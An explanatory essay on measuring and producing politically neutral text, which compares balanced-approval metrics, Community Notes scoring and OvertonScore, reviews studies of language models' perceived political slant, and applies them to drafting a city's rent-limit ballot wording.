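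Maximum equal approval can also select a much worse draft when there are few to choose from. Suppose one draft scores 0.30 and 0.45, and the only other scores 0.60 and 0.44. Both are on the frontier, the first only because its second score is 0.01 higher. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.16, so the rule selects the first draft, which lowers one side's approval by 0.30 to raise the other's by 0.01. Choosing the draft with the highest minimum score avoids this mistake, as does comparing the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference.

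*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* treats the difference, the ratio and the highest minimum as reasonable versions of the same idea. In its data they produced almost the same winners, largely because one kind of answer usually scored nearly the same with both sides. Someone comparing five or six ballot titles can't count on the same pattern, so the highest minimum is the safer measure.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across viewpoints

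All of these rules require the drafter to know which side each rater is on. X, formerly Twitter, uses a scoring rule that infers it. In its Community Notes programme, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. (Software can now submit notes too, but people still rate them.) An early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, recount, outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this. Wojcik and his colleagues at Twitter replaced it with a model that predicts every rating:

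predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term reflects how lenient a person is in general. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and their product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The system searches for the values of all these terms that best reproduce the actual ratings, which count as 0, 0.5 or 1, without being told who is conservative or liberal. The note term is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain.

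An invented example shows why this rewards agreement. Half the raters have viewpoint +1 and half −1, all are equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.3. A partisan note gets 1 from every rater at +1 and 0 from every rater at −1. The model can reproduce these ratings only with a note term of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Another note, which averages 0.8 in both camps, gets a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0. If the raters at +1 instead outnumber the others nine to one, the partisan note's plain average rises to 0.9, above the other note's 0.8, but its note term stays at 0.2 because the viewpoints already account for the extra approval.

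As of November 2026, X's main model requires a note term of at least 0.40, according to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same 0.40 threshold. It also reports that notes at −0.08 or below are labelled "not helpful", while those in between need more ratings. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

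The 0.40 threshold is harder to reach than my simplified case suggests, because the real model penalises large rater and note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

It also pulls the note term towards zero while ratings are few. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. To reach the threshold with k real ratings, a note's average unexplained approval has to be at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k), which is 0.76 for ten ratings and 0.44 for a hundred. As a result, even a mildly favourable rating can push a note back below the threshold.

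In the invented case, the note term is the average of the two camps' scores minus the overall mean, and the note's viewpoint is half the gap between those scores. Community Notes is therefore closer to the highest sum, with equal weight for each camp and a limit on the gap, than to maximum equal approval. A note that averages 1.0 with one camp and 0.4 with the other would just reach the threshold of 0.40. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the threshold as ensuring that both camps' predicted ratings are high enough, which is a little too strong, at least in this simple version.

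The rater term, however, solves a problem that maximum equal approval does not. If we add a draft E to the rent example, with scores of 0.50 and 0.70, draft B still wins. But residents who want to end the limit might mark every draft down by 0.15, because they distrust the city or hope to gain by it. B would then score 0.62 and 0.45, and E would score 0.50 and 0.55. Both maximum equal approval and the highest minimum would now select E, the draft those residents already preferred. D would still have the highest sum, since every draft would lose the same amount.

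Community Notes would account for that kind of harshness in its rater term. A drafter could do something similar by having the same people rate a few texts on unrelated subjects, then adjusting for how harshly each side rates in general. This adjustment would not correct for people who mark down only selected drafts. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

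A city clerk could hardly use the whole model, because it needs ratings of many texts from the same people before it can estimate where they stand. Its raters also judge whether a note helps readers understand a post, not whether a description of a dispute is fair.

### OvertonScore and the number of views represented

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many of the existing viewpoints a text represents. They named their OvertonScore after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. Participants write a short statement of their own view on a question and vote on at least ten statements by other people. They also rate, from 1 to 5, how fully each model's answer represents their perspective. A clustering program then groups people who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint. If a group's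 average rating is at least 4, the answer covers that viewpoint. For a single question,

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions. On gun control the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66.

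This can lead to a very different choice of draft. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on the approval scale. If the scores in the rent example were ratings of representation, the one-sided draft A would have a coverage of 0.5, because it satisfies one of the two groups, and B, C and D would all have zero. Coverage is the same whether a draft narrowly fails to represent a group or infuriates it.

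*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* makes a different criticism, that an OvertonScore always improves as a text includes more perspectives, whereas approval may fall when the text gives space to opponents or becomes tediously long. "Always" is too strong, since real people supply the ratings and some may feel less represented when the text presents their opponents' views well. But length is a real concern, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the measure to statements rated by AI agents standing in for lawmakers, also warns that longer texts could inflate the score. Coverage is therefore of little use for a ballot title, but it suits a longer issue description, where the drafter wants to know whether she has left anyone out.

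Representing more views may not make a text look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their OvertonScores with another study's ratings of political slant and found that people tended to see the higher-scoring models as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). They suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. But the comparison covered only seven models, and with so few, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

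### Who counts as a side

Any of these measures can mislead if the drafter divides people into the wrong groups. Political party is the easiest division to use, but if each party in the city splits evenly over the rent limit, Draft A would score 0.625 with both parties and look balanced, even though the two sides of the rent dispute score it 0.80 and 0.45.

Stray and his co-authors avoid this by asking participants about the issue itself, for example whether abortion should be legal. Their American data support this choice. Views on labour unions and the death penalty corresponded poorly to the general liberal–conservative divide, and most participants took the liberal side on some of the four issues they were asked about and the conservative side on others.

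Sorting people by their position on an issue requires a question, and its wording can also be biased. California's Proposition 58 had far less support when the description mentioned the repeal, so that description and the official label would have produced very different groups of supporters and opponents. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* uses questions close to those in established surveys, which makes the groups comparable with earlier polls but doesn't make the questions neutral. A drafter could sort people with two differently worded questions and check whether the same draft wins both times.

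Many disputes have more than two sides. Some residents who oppose repeal may want to keep the 3% limit, while others want a complete freeze on rents. The highest minimum still works with three or more groups, because the drafter can still look for the draft whose least satisfied group is most satisfied. For maximum equal approval, she has to decide what "closest to equal" means, perhaps the smallest gap between the highest and lowest scores. With either measure, each added group can lead to a draft that all the others like less.

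Community Notes needs no fixed groups, but it places every rater on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting" (fitting the model to chance patterns in the data) and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Until then, the model can place people close together even when they disagree about something unrelated to that line.

A measure also needs a threshold below which a view is too rare to count. Stray and his co-authors recommend for future work a method of choosing representative groups that could set this threshold. To choose k sides from a survey of n people, the method represents any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. In a survey of 1,000 residents, a group would need 250 people if there were four sides and 100 if there were ten. The method counts the people who hold a position without judging whether the position is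 plausible. Somebody still has to choose k and decide how similar the views in a group must be.

Stray's proposal also depends on context. He thinks a chatbot doesn't need to hedge about the shape of the earth for most users, but should give the best flat-earth arguments to someone who believes them, or to everyone if an important policy depended on the question. A ballot title can't adapt to its reader. Stray admits that deciding which groups are significant may be the hardest part of his proposal, and that an adversary could make a position seem more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data. Coverage measures have the same weakness because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

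### Why the sides should count equally, and when they perhaps should not

Suppose 90% of residents want to keep the rent limit and 10% want to end it. If the city averages everyone's ratings, draft A wins with 0.765, against 0.688 for D and 0.618 for B. Draft B wins under maximum equal approval, because the two sides count equally whatever their size. Each resident who wants to end the limit then has nine times the weight of one who wants to keep it.

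Stray defends this by arguing that people with opposing views have equal dignity, even if their views do not have equal merit. He and his co-authors also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be in the 10% would be unlikely to agree to a rule that lets the city ignore them.

Their other argument is practical and comes from conflict mediation, where neutrality helps keep both sides' trust. If a source of information pleases only the majority, the minority will go elsewhere, and the two sides will no longer share an account of the dispute. For ballot wording, this seems the strongest reason, because both sides have to vote on the same text and the losers have to accept the result. Stray and his co-authors allow, however, that approval in proportion to each side's size may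 sometimes be preferable.

Critics object that equal treatment creates false balance, as they did with the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the worry that such neutrality gives equal air time to fringe views, and says many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversy altogether. Equal approval does not require equal air time, since a side may be content with one accurate sentence. But a side that rejects an established fact could withhold its approval until the text treats the fact as doubtful.

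Stray and his co-authors reply that most real controversies are partly about values. They also expect each side's objections to keep the winning text accurate, but they leave testing that to future research. Meanwhile, a city can check whether each draft correctly states the current limit, the legal effect and the cost, then ask both sides to rate only the accurate drafts.

A related objection is that repeating a harmful idea helps it spread. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* argues that leaving an idea out no longer works once it has enough followers to cause a recognisable controversy, and that factions shut out of democratic politics tend to attack it. The paper makes an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

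The objection about power is harder to answer. Where one side is much stronger, treating the two alike may only preserve its advantage. Stray and his co-authors reply that the weaker side is often smaller and so gains from equal weight, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The first reply fails in the rent example if the 10% who want to end the limit own most of the city's housing and pay for most of the campaign, because equal weight would then give extra influence to people who already have plenty. Stray and his co-authors accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some situations, but they do not say which situations.

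## What models write when asked for neutral text

Once a drafter has chosen a measure of acceptance, the quickest way to get drafts to test is to ask a language model. The result depends on whether she asks for balance, how she words the request and how much space she allows. The large studies all had models answer political questions, mostly in a paragraph or more. Their results apply fairly directly to issue descriptions, but only loosely to survey questions and ballot titles.

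### Which way readers think models lean

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who each made 18 judgments, for a total of 180,126. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that people said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers used these judgments to calculate an average slant for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats.

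OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. People thought it favoured Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and neither party on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. People thought it favoured Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither party on 21. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions.

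Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left slant in the models of seven. In the Beirut experiment, each camp thought the coverage favoured its opponents, but here many Democrats said the answers favoured their own party. Partisan suspicion may explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but it can't explain why Democrats saw a slant towards their own side.

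Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to be neutral. The instruction significantly reduced the left slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The neutral answers contained more words like "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, for instance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Without the instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition and not mentioned victims' families or deterrence.

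It is unclear how much of the improvement came from including the other side's arguments and how much from the cautious vocabulary. The difference matters for short texts, which have little room for that vocabulary. A ballot title that calls rent limits "a complex matter requiring careful consideration" leaves no room to tell voters what the measure does.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that a response can have no slant and still leave both sides dissatisfied, as a refusal to answer might. Hall does report in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that readers had judged unslanted. But people may be reluctant to call an answer they already like slanted, so the comparison between answers written with and without the instruction to be neutral is better evidence that neutrality itself pleases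 readers.

### Approval from both sides on 20 issues

Westwood and his colleagues divided readers by party. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray et al., May 2026) instead divided them by their position on each issue and asked whether they approved of what they read. Stray and his co-authors released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

Stray and his co-authors chose 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and collected ten questions on each from Reddit. Two of the ten were neutral and eight leaned for or against a policy, four of them strongly. The researchers adapted this grading from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). "Should Abortion be legal?" counted as neutral, and "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" counted as against affirmative action. They edited the posts only lightly, mostly to turn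 statements into questions, and wrote one neutral question themselves because they could find none on school vouchers.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered all 200 questions. For these default responses, the researchers asked for 150 words with light formatting and said nothing about balance. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced response presenting both cases. That made eight answers per question, or 1,600 in all.

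The 7,434 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each received four of the 20 issues at random, stated a position on each, and read one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. They rated seven statements about the answer and the model, including "I approve of this AI response". The approval scores below come from that statement, averaged over all 20 issues.

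| Type of response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was on the Pareto frontier | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
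| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced response had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, meaning that its two scores were the closest of any response on the Pareto frontier. GPT's default was the most lopsided of the five. Asking the same model for balance raised its score with the conservative side by 0.08 and lowered its score with the liberal side by 0.03.

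Grok's default scores were almost as equal as those of the balanced response, but only because neither side liked its answers much. They were on the frontier for just one issue. The scores were also near equal only on average. Grok did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four defaults did better with liberals overall, but most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. A drafter therefore can't correct for a model's lean by always shifting its wording to the right.

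These rankings do not match those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. In their update with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had the strongest left slant and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one. In PARETO, Claude's default had a slightly smaller gap than Gemini's. The studies used different model versions and questions, and their readers judged different things. Anyone choosing a model for drafting should test the version they will use.

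### The instruction for a balanced response

To get balanced text, Stray and his co-authors first had GPT-5.4 argue each side separately. They asked it for a 150-word answer to the Reddit question from the perspective of people who approve of the policy, and another from the perspective of people who oppose it. The model had to "write in a declarative tone" and present the arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters or adding that it had no opinions.

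They then gave the model the question and both arguments, with a second instruction for an answer in four paragraphs:

1. A brief opening that addresses the question directly and acknowledges that there are several perspectives.
2. A shorter version of the first argument.
3. A shorter version of the other argument, "the SAME length as Paragraph 2".
4. A brief closing on the trade-offs, tied to the details of the question. "Do not take a side."

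The whole answer had to be plain text of at most 150 words, without headings or labels. The argument for the policy came first for half of the questions and second for the rest. The researchers regenerated any answer that ran over the limit or in which the two sides' paragraphs filled different numbers of lines on the screen.

Any of these steps might account for the result, because the study did not test them separately. Perhaps a one-line request for both sides would have done as well. Arguing each case first may also have made the difference, since it keeps the model from writing a full argument for one side and a token paragraph for the other. Claude and Gemini did not write any balanced responses. Claude's default was only 0.04 behind GPT's balanced response with the conservative side and slightly ahead with the liberal side, so a balanced version from Claude might have won several of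 the 12 issues.

### What a score of 0.68 means

On this scale, "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. A score of 0.68 is therefore slightly below "agree", and it does not mean that 68% of people approved. The average also does not show how divided each side was.

In the researchers' analysis of comments, 42% of participants gave the balanced response they read an average of at least 0.75 across all seven statements, and 4% gave it 0.25 or less. For default responses, the shares were 37% and 7%. Most readers of a balanced response were therefore between indifferent and mildly approving, and few were hostile.

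On every issue, at least one type of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes this as a high rate of approval, which seems generous for a score closer to "neither" than to "agree". It is still well above the average score people gave to arguments for the other side, which was less than 0.5.

The results for a single issue are also less certain than the averages. The participants rated 29,736 answers, or about 186 for each combination of issue and response type, with roughly 90 from each side. Suppose the ratings on a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, a little more than one step on the scale. The 95% margin on one side's score is then about 0.06, and the margin on the gap between the two sides is nearly 0.09. A response with no true gap could easily show a gap of 0.05 and lose to a response that really favours one side. The results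 are therefore too imprecise to reliably identify the winner on a single issue, such as the death penalty.

The average over 20 issues uses about 1,800 ratings from each side, so the same calculation gives a margin of less than 0.02. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the ratings are clustered, with many people rating the same text. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the balanced instruction's 0.08 gain among conservatives.

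Each score also combines answers to ten different questions. A single text received only about 19 ratings, nine or ten from each side, so the margin of error on one side's score is about 0.19. PARETO therefore gives good evidence that a certain instruction to a model works on average, but it can't show that any particular paragraph is acceptable. A city that uses the same instruction for its rent description will still have to test the text the model writes.

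### Where balance costs the most

People prefer a text that argues their own side to one that presents both. On average, the drop in approval was modest, from about 0.75 to just under 0.70 among both liberals and conservatives. But approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services.

Stray and his co-authors attribute the large drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. They argue that the texts were not biased, since each side always got one paragraph. Some comments support this, including one participant's remark about a balanced answer on school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". But giving each side a paragraph does not ensure that both paragraphs are equally good. An argument against abortion may lose more than the opposing argument when a model cuts each from 150 words to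 50. The closing paragraph may also have contributed to the drops, because someone who regards abortion as the killing of a child is unlikely to think that a list of trade-offs describes the dispute fairly. Among people who disliked a balanced response, 7% complained that it treated a moral question as a matter of costs and benefits.

Of the participants who strongly disliked a balanced response, 45% called it one-sided, even though it devoted a paragraph to each position. This resembles the hostile media effect. The figure is approximate, because the group was small (about 70 people by a rough calculation) and a language model sorted the comments into categories. Another 20% found the text unclear or incoherent, compared with 10% of those who disliked a default response. Fitting two opposed arguments and two framing paragraphs into 150 words apparently makes the text harder to read.

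### Charged questions

All types of response received less approval when the Reddit question was politically or emotionally charged, and approval fell most for the default responses. The difference was statistically significant for both mildly and very charged questions.

A question like "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" assumes that the increase benefits no one. If the model accepts the assumption, it offends supporters of the increase, and if it corrects the assumption, opponents may feel dismissed. About a quarter of the people who disliked a default response said it ignored the questioner's perspective or context. One participant objected when Claude, writing about birthright citizenship, called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend".

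A city clerk works from charged material such as preambles written by a measure's sponsors and wording suggested by campaigns, rather than angry questions from Reddit. If she pastes a landlords' association letter into her request and asks for a summary, the draft may adopt the letter's premises, just as an answer can adopt the premises of a question. PARETO did not test this. The sensible precaution is to separate the operative legal text from the advocacy and label each for the model.

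### The dispute over thirty-word answers

PARETO's 150-word limit left room for two short cases, but a test published by the Washington Post in June 2026 allowed much less space. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the 30 questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall to several models and told them to write "no more than 30 words" at a ninth-grade reading level. Schaul also told them not to use the first person, mention the instructions or add "a title" to "the essay". Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions with a longer word limit.

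A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both kinds in 57%. Gemini gave both in more than 90% of its answers. OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, usually with more space for context.

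A critic then reran the test on GPT-5.5, the ChatGPT model in question, and on Claude Opus 4.8, removing the instructions in stages.

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | similar to the Post's | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
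| Without instructions, and without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row should be read separately from the others, because the critic produced its result by dropping questions. The critic kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, a question about using the military to conquer territory for resources, whose supposedly right-wing answer most Republicans reject. That is a reasonable objection to the Post's list, but it doesn't help a drafter decide how to instruct a model.

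Removing the word limit reduced one-sided answers by roughly 20 percentage points for each model. For GPT-5.5, removing the remaining instructions had a larger effect, 28 points, although none of them mentioned politics. The critic suspected that the word "essay" was partly responsible, since essays often argue for one position. Tests of individual sentences gave results consistent with this, but the differences were within the margin of error, so it is only a plausible guess.

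In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) also found that small changes to a prompt often changed the political bias they measured. They collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, and the measured bias was generally further to the left in models trained to follow instructions.

The critic is right that the Post's figures exaggerate what ordinary ChatGPT users see. But the Post's measurement seems sound, since the critic got similar results under the same conditions. Those artificial conditions are the relevant ones for someone who drafts short texts, because a survey question rarely needs thirty words and a title may have only eight.

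Lack of space does not fully explain the one-sided answers, though, because Gemini included both sides under the same 30-word limit. Seventeen words are enough for the rent dispute: "Supporters of repeal say the limit discourages building. Opponents say many tenants could not stay without it." GPT-5.5 had room to write something like this but usually took a position instead. The Post tested the models' default behavior and did not tell them to avoid taking a position, so its results do not show how well they would do if the instructions also called for balance.

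Including both sides is an easy standard to meet. The critic also had two newer models rescore the answers to the remaining questions more strictly. Even with no instructions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left-leaning case, often while presenting the other side fairly. Because models did this scoring, it needs to be checked against human readers' judgments. But the result is consistent with PARETO, where GPT's default response was noticeably more popular with liberals.

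### Writing the request

The evidence favours asking for balance explicitly and describing the form it should take. For the rent description, a drafter could adapt the method from PARETO by first having the model argue for ending the limit and for keeping it, in separate requests, and then writing:

> Below are the legal text of the measure and two arguments. In no more than 120 words, state what the law does now and what a yes vote would change. Then give each side's case in one paragraph of equal length, beginning "Supporters of repeal argue" and "Opponents argue". Do not add a conclusion.

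This instruction puts the legal facts first because voters need them and both sides can check them. It also requires the final answer to attribute its claims, which the original did not. Unattributed claims might be acceptable in a chatbot's reply, but a city can't print a landlord's forecast as its own. The closing paragraph on trade-offs is removed to leave more space for the arguments, and because some readers will reject the idea that there is a trade-off. These changes are reasonable guesses that the city would have to test, since PARETO's scores are for the original instruction.

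Someone also has to decide the order of the arguments. Stray and his co-authors could alternate it across 200 questions so that neither side had an advantage overall, but a city writing a single description has to put one side first. It can flip a coin or follow a fixed rule, such as always starting with the supporters of a measure. Either is easier to defend than letting the model choose.

The drafter should also request several versions, because the same instruction can produce both slanted and fair drafts. Requesting each version in a separate conversation is safer than requesting them all at once, because later versions in a list may just rephrase earlier ones.

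A ballot title needs a different request. One paragraph per side obviously doesn't fit, and shortening the balanced response until it does would leave a fragment of each argument. The title has to achieve neutrality by leaving the arguments out. After giving the model the legal text and both cases, the drafter might write:

> Write a ballot title of at most 12 words. State how the measure changes the law. Give no reason for or against it. Where possible, avoid terms that appear in only one of the two arguments.

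The two cases now help the model identify partisan vocabulary. If "tenant protections" appears only in the case for keeping the limit and "price controls" only in the case for ending it, the title should probably use neither. The instructions need to allow exceptions, since one side may avoid a word precisely because it is accurate. In California in 2016, supporters of Proposition 58 had good reason not to mention that it repealed an existing law. A strict ban on one-sided terms could have removed "repeal" from the title, so the instruction to name the legal change has to take priority.

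The same request would work for a survey question with the answer choices added. The drafter should also say that the text is a question for respondents, because otherwise the model may answer it, as all the models in these studies did.

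## Revising a draft from both sides' objections

With a careful request, the city can get several plausible drafts of its rent description. Tenants and landlords know which facts and arguments matter to their case, so they will still find faults that the clerk and the model missed. Someone then has to decide which complaints to act on, since a change that satisfies landlords may well annoy tenants.

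### Advocates as reviewers

Organisations that consult the public revised texts this way long before language models existed. In a Deliberative Poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, a random sample of citizens reads a briefing, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers a survey. The organisers draft the briefing and show it to an advisory committee with members from the opposing camps. The members object to errors, missing arguments and slanted phrases, and the organisers rewrite the text until the committee accepts it. The balanced briefing is meant to give participants a shared, informed starting point, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

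The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland does something similar for online surveys. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal before Congress, judge arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. Congressional staff from both parties and experts on each side review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest ones each side has. The researchers make the changes themselves, whereas Oregon has a committee of supporters and opponents write the explanation of a ballot measure.

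Advocates make good reviewers because they know the law and will spot a weak version of their own argument. But they are few, the organiser chooses them, and they may bargain over wording for tactical reasons. They can also agree on a sentence that would baffle ordinary tenants and landlords. Asking hundreds of residents for objections would avoid some of these problems, but would produce more comments than a clerk could work into a text by hand.

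### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does this kind of rewriting. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It produces group statements, which are texts meant to express a position that every member of a discussion group can endorse. The members never talk to each other. For each question, the process has six steps:

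1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions average 65 words.
2. A language model takes all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winners, which the members then rank themselves.
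5. Each member privately writes a critique of the statement that won the members' vote.
6. The language model takes the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and writes new candidates. These go through the same predicted and real elections, and the members finally choose between the initial statement and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. It stops after one round of critiques, whether or not anyone still objects.

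To predict rankings, the smaller model gives each statement a score r for each person. The researchers trained it on real rankings, using a standard formula for the chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)]

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2 for a certain tenant, the model predicts a 73% chance that she prefers A.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win. Near-duplicates don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 candidates.

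Each person has one vote, so a majority can decide the outcome. In a group of three tenants and two landlords, a statement that all three tenants rank first beats every other statement by at least three votes to two, however much the landlords dislike it.

In 2022, Michiel Bakker and his co-authors described a predecessor of the system that used rules based on how strongly people liked each statement. These ranged from one that gives everyone's preferences equal weight to one that considers only the most dissatisfied person. The latter rule is the highest minimum applied to individuals instead of sides. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that this approach has two drawbacks: nobody knows whether one person's strong dislike equals another's, and people can gain influence by exaggerating.

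The Habermas Machine is old for its field. Both of its models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, and the researchers collected their data in 2023. They also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training. It predicted people's rankings less accurately than the small trained model. Current models would surely write better candidate statements, but the Gemini result suggests that they may not reliably predict what tenants and landlords will accept.

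### Whether critiques improve the text

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts, since neither they nor the machine could revise in response to critiques. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

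A set of 155 raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by amateurs. They found no significant difference on the two questions closest to neutrality, which were whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions and whether it included the minority's view. The paper's abstract mentions that people rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased", which readers could mistake for a finding that they were fairer summaries. The outside raters did think these statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but a text can hide its author's opinion and still summarise other people's badly.

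The evidence for revision is stronger. In three experiments with a total of 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply preferred the text they saw last or one they had worked on, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the objections made a difference.

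Critiques also gave the minority more influence. The researchers used a program to convert each opinion and statement into numbers representing its meaning, then measured where it fell between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The majority's opinions still had a weight of 0.64 after the revision, whereas treating the two sides equally would mean a weight of 0.50 each.

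### Why a group statement is not a neutral description

A group discussing the rent limit might endorse the statement "We believe tenants need protection from sudden increases, but the city should let owners recover the cost of repairs." This may be a sensible compromise, but it would be a poor description of the ballot measure because it recommends a policy that is not on the ballot.

People who endorse a group statement usually agree with what it recommends, but someone can approve of a neutral description while firmly opposing half of the arguments in it. However, Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may also endorse a group statement because it records their disagreement fairly. In 2026 they listed "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as one form that common ground can take. A statement like this is closer to a neutral description of the issue, but it still covers only one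 group's views and may leave out a position that none of its members held.

| | Group statement | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| What people submit | Opinions, then critiques | Objections, and the best case for their own side |
| What they are asked | Whether they personally agree | Whether the text represents their view fairly alongside others |
| How ratings are combined | One vote per person | Equal weight for each side |
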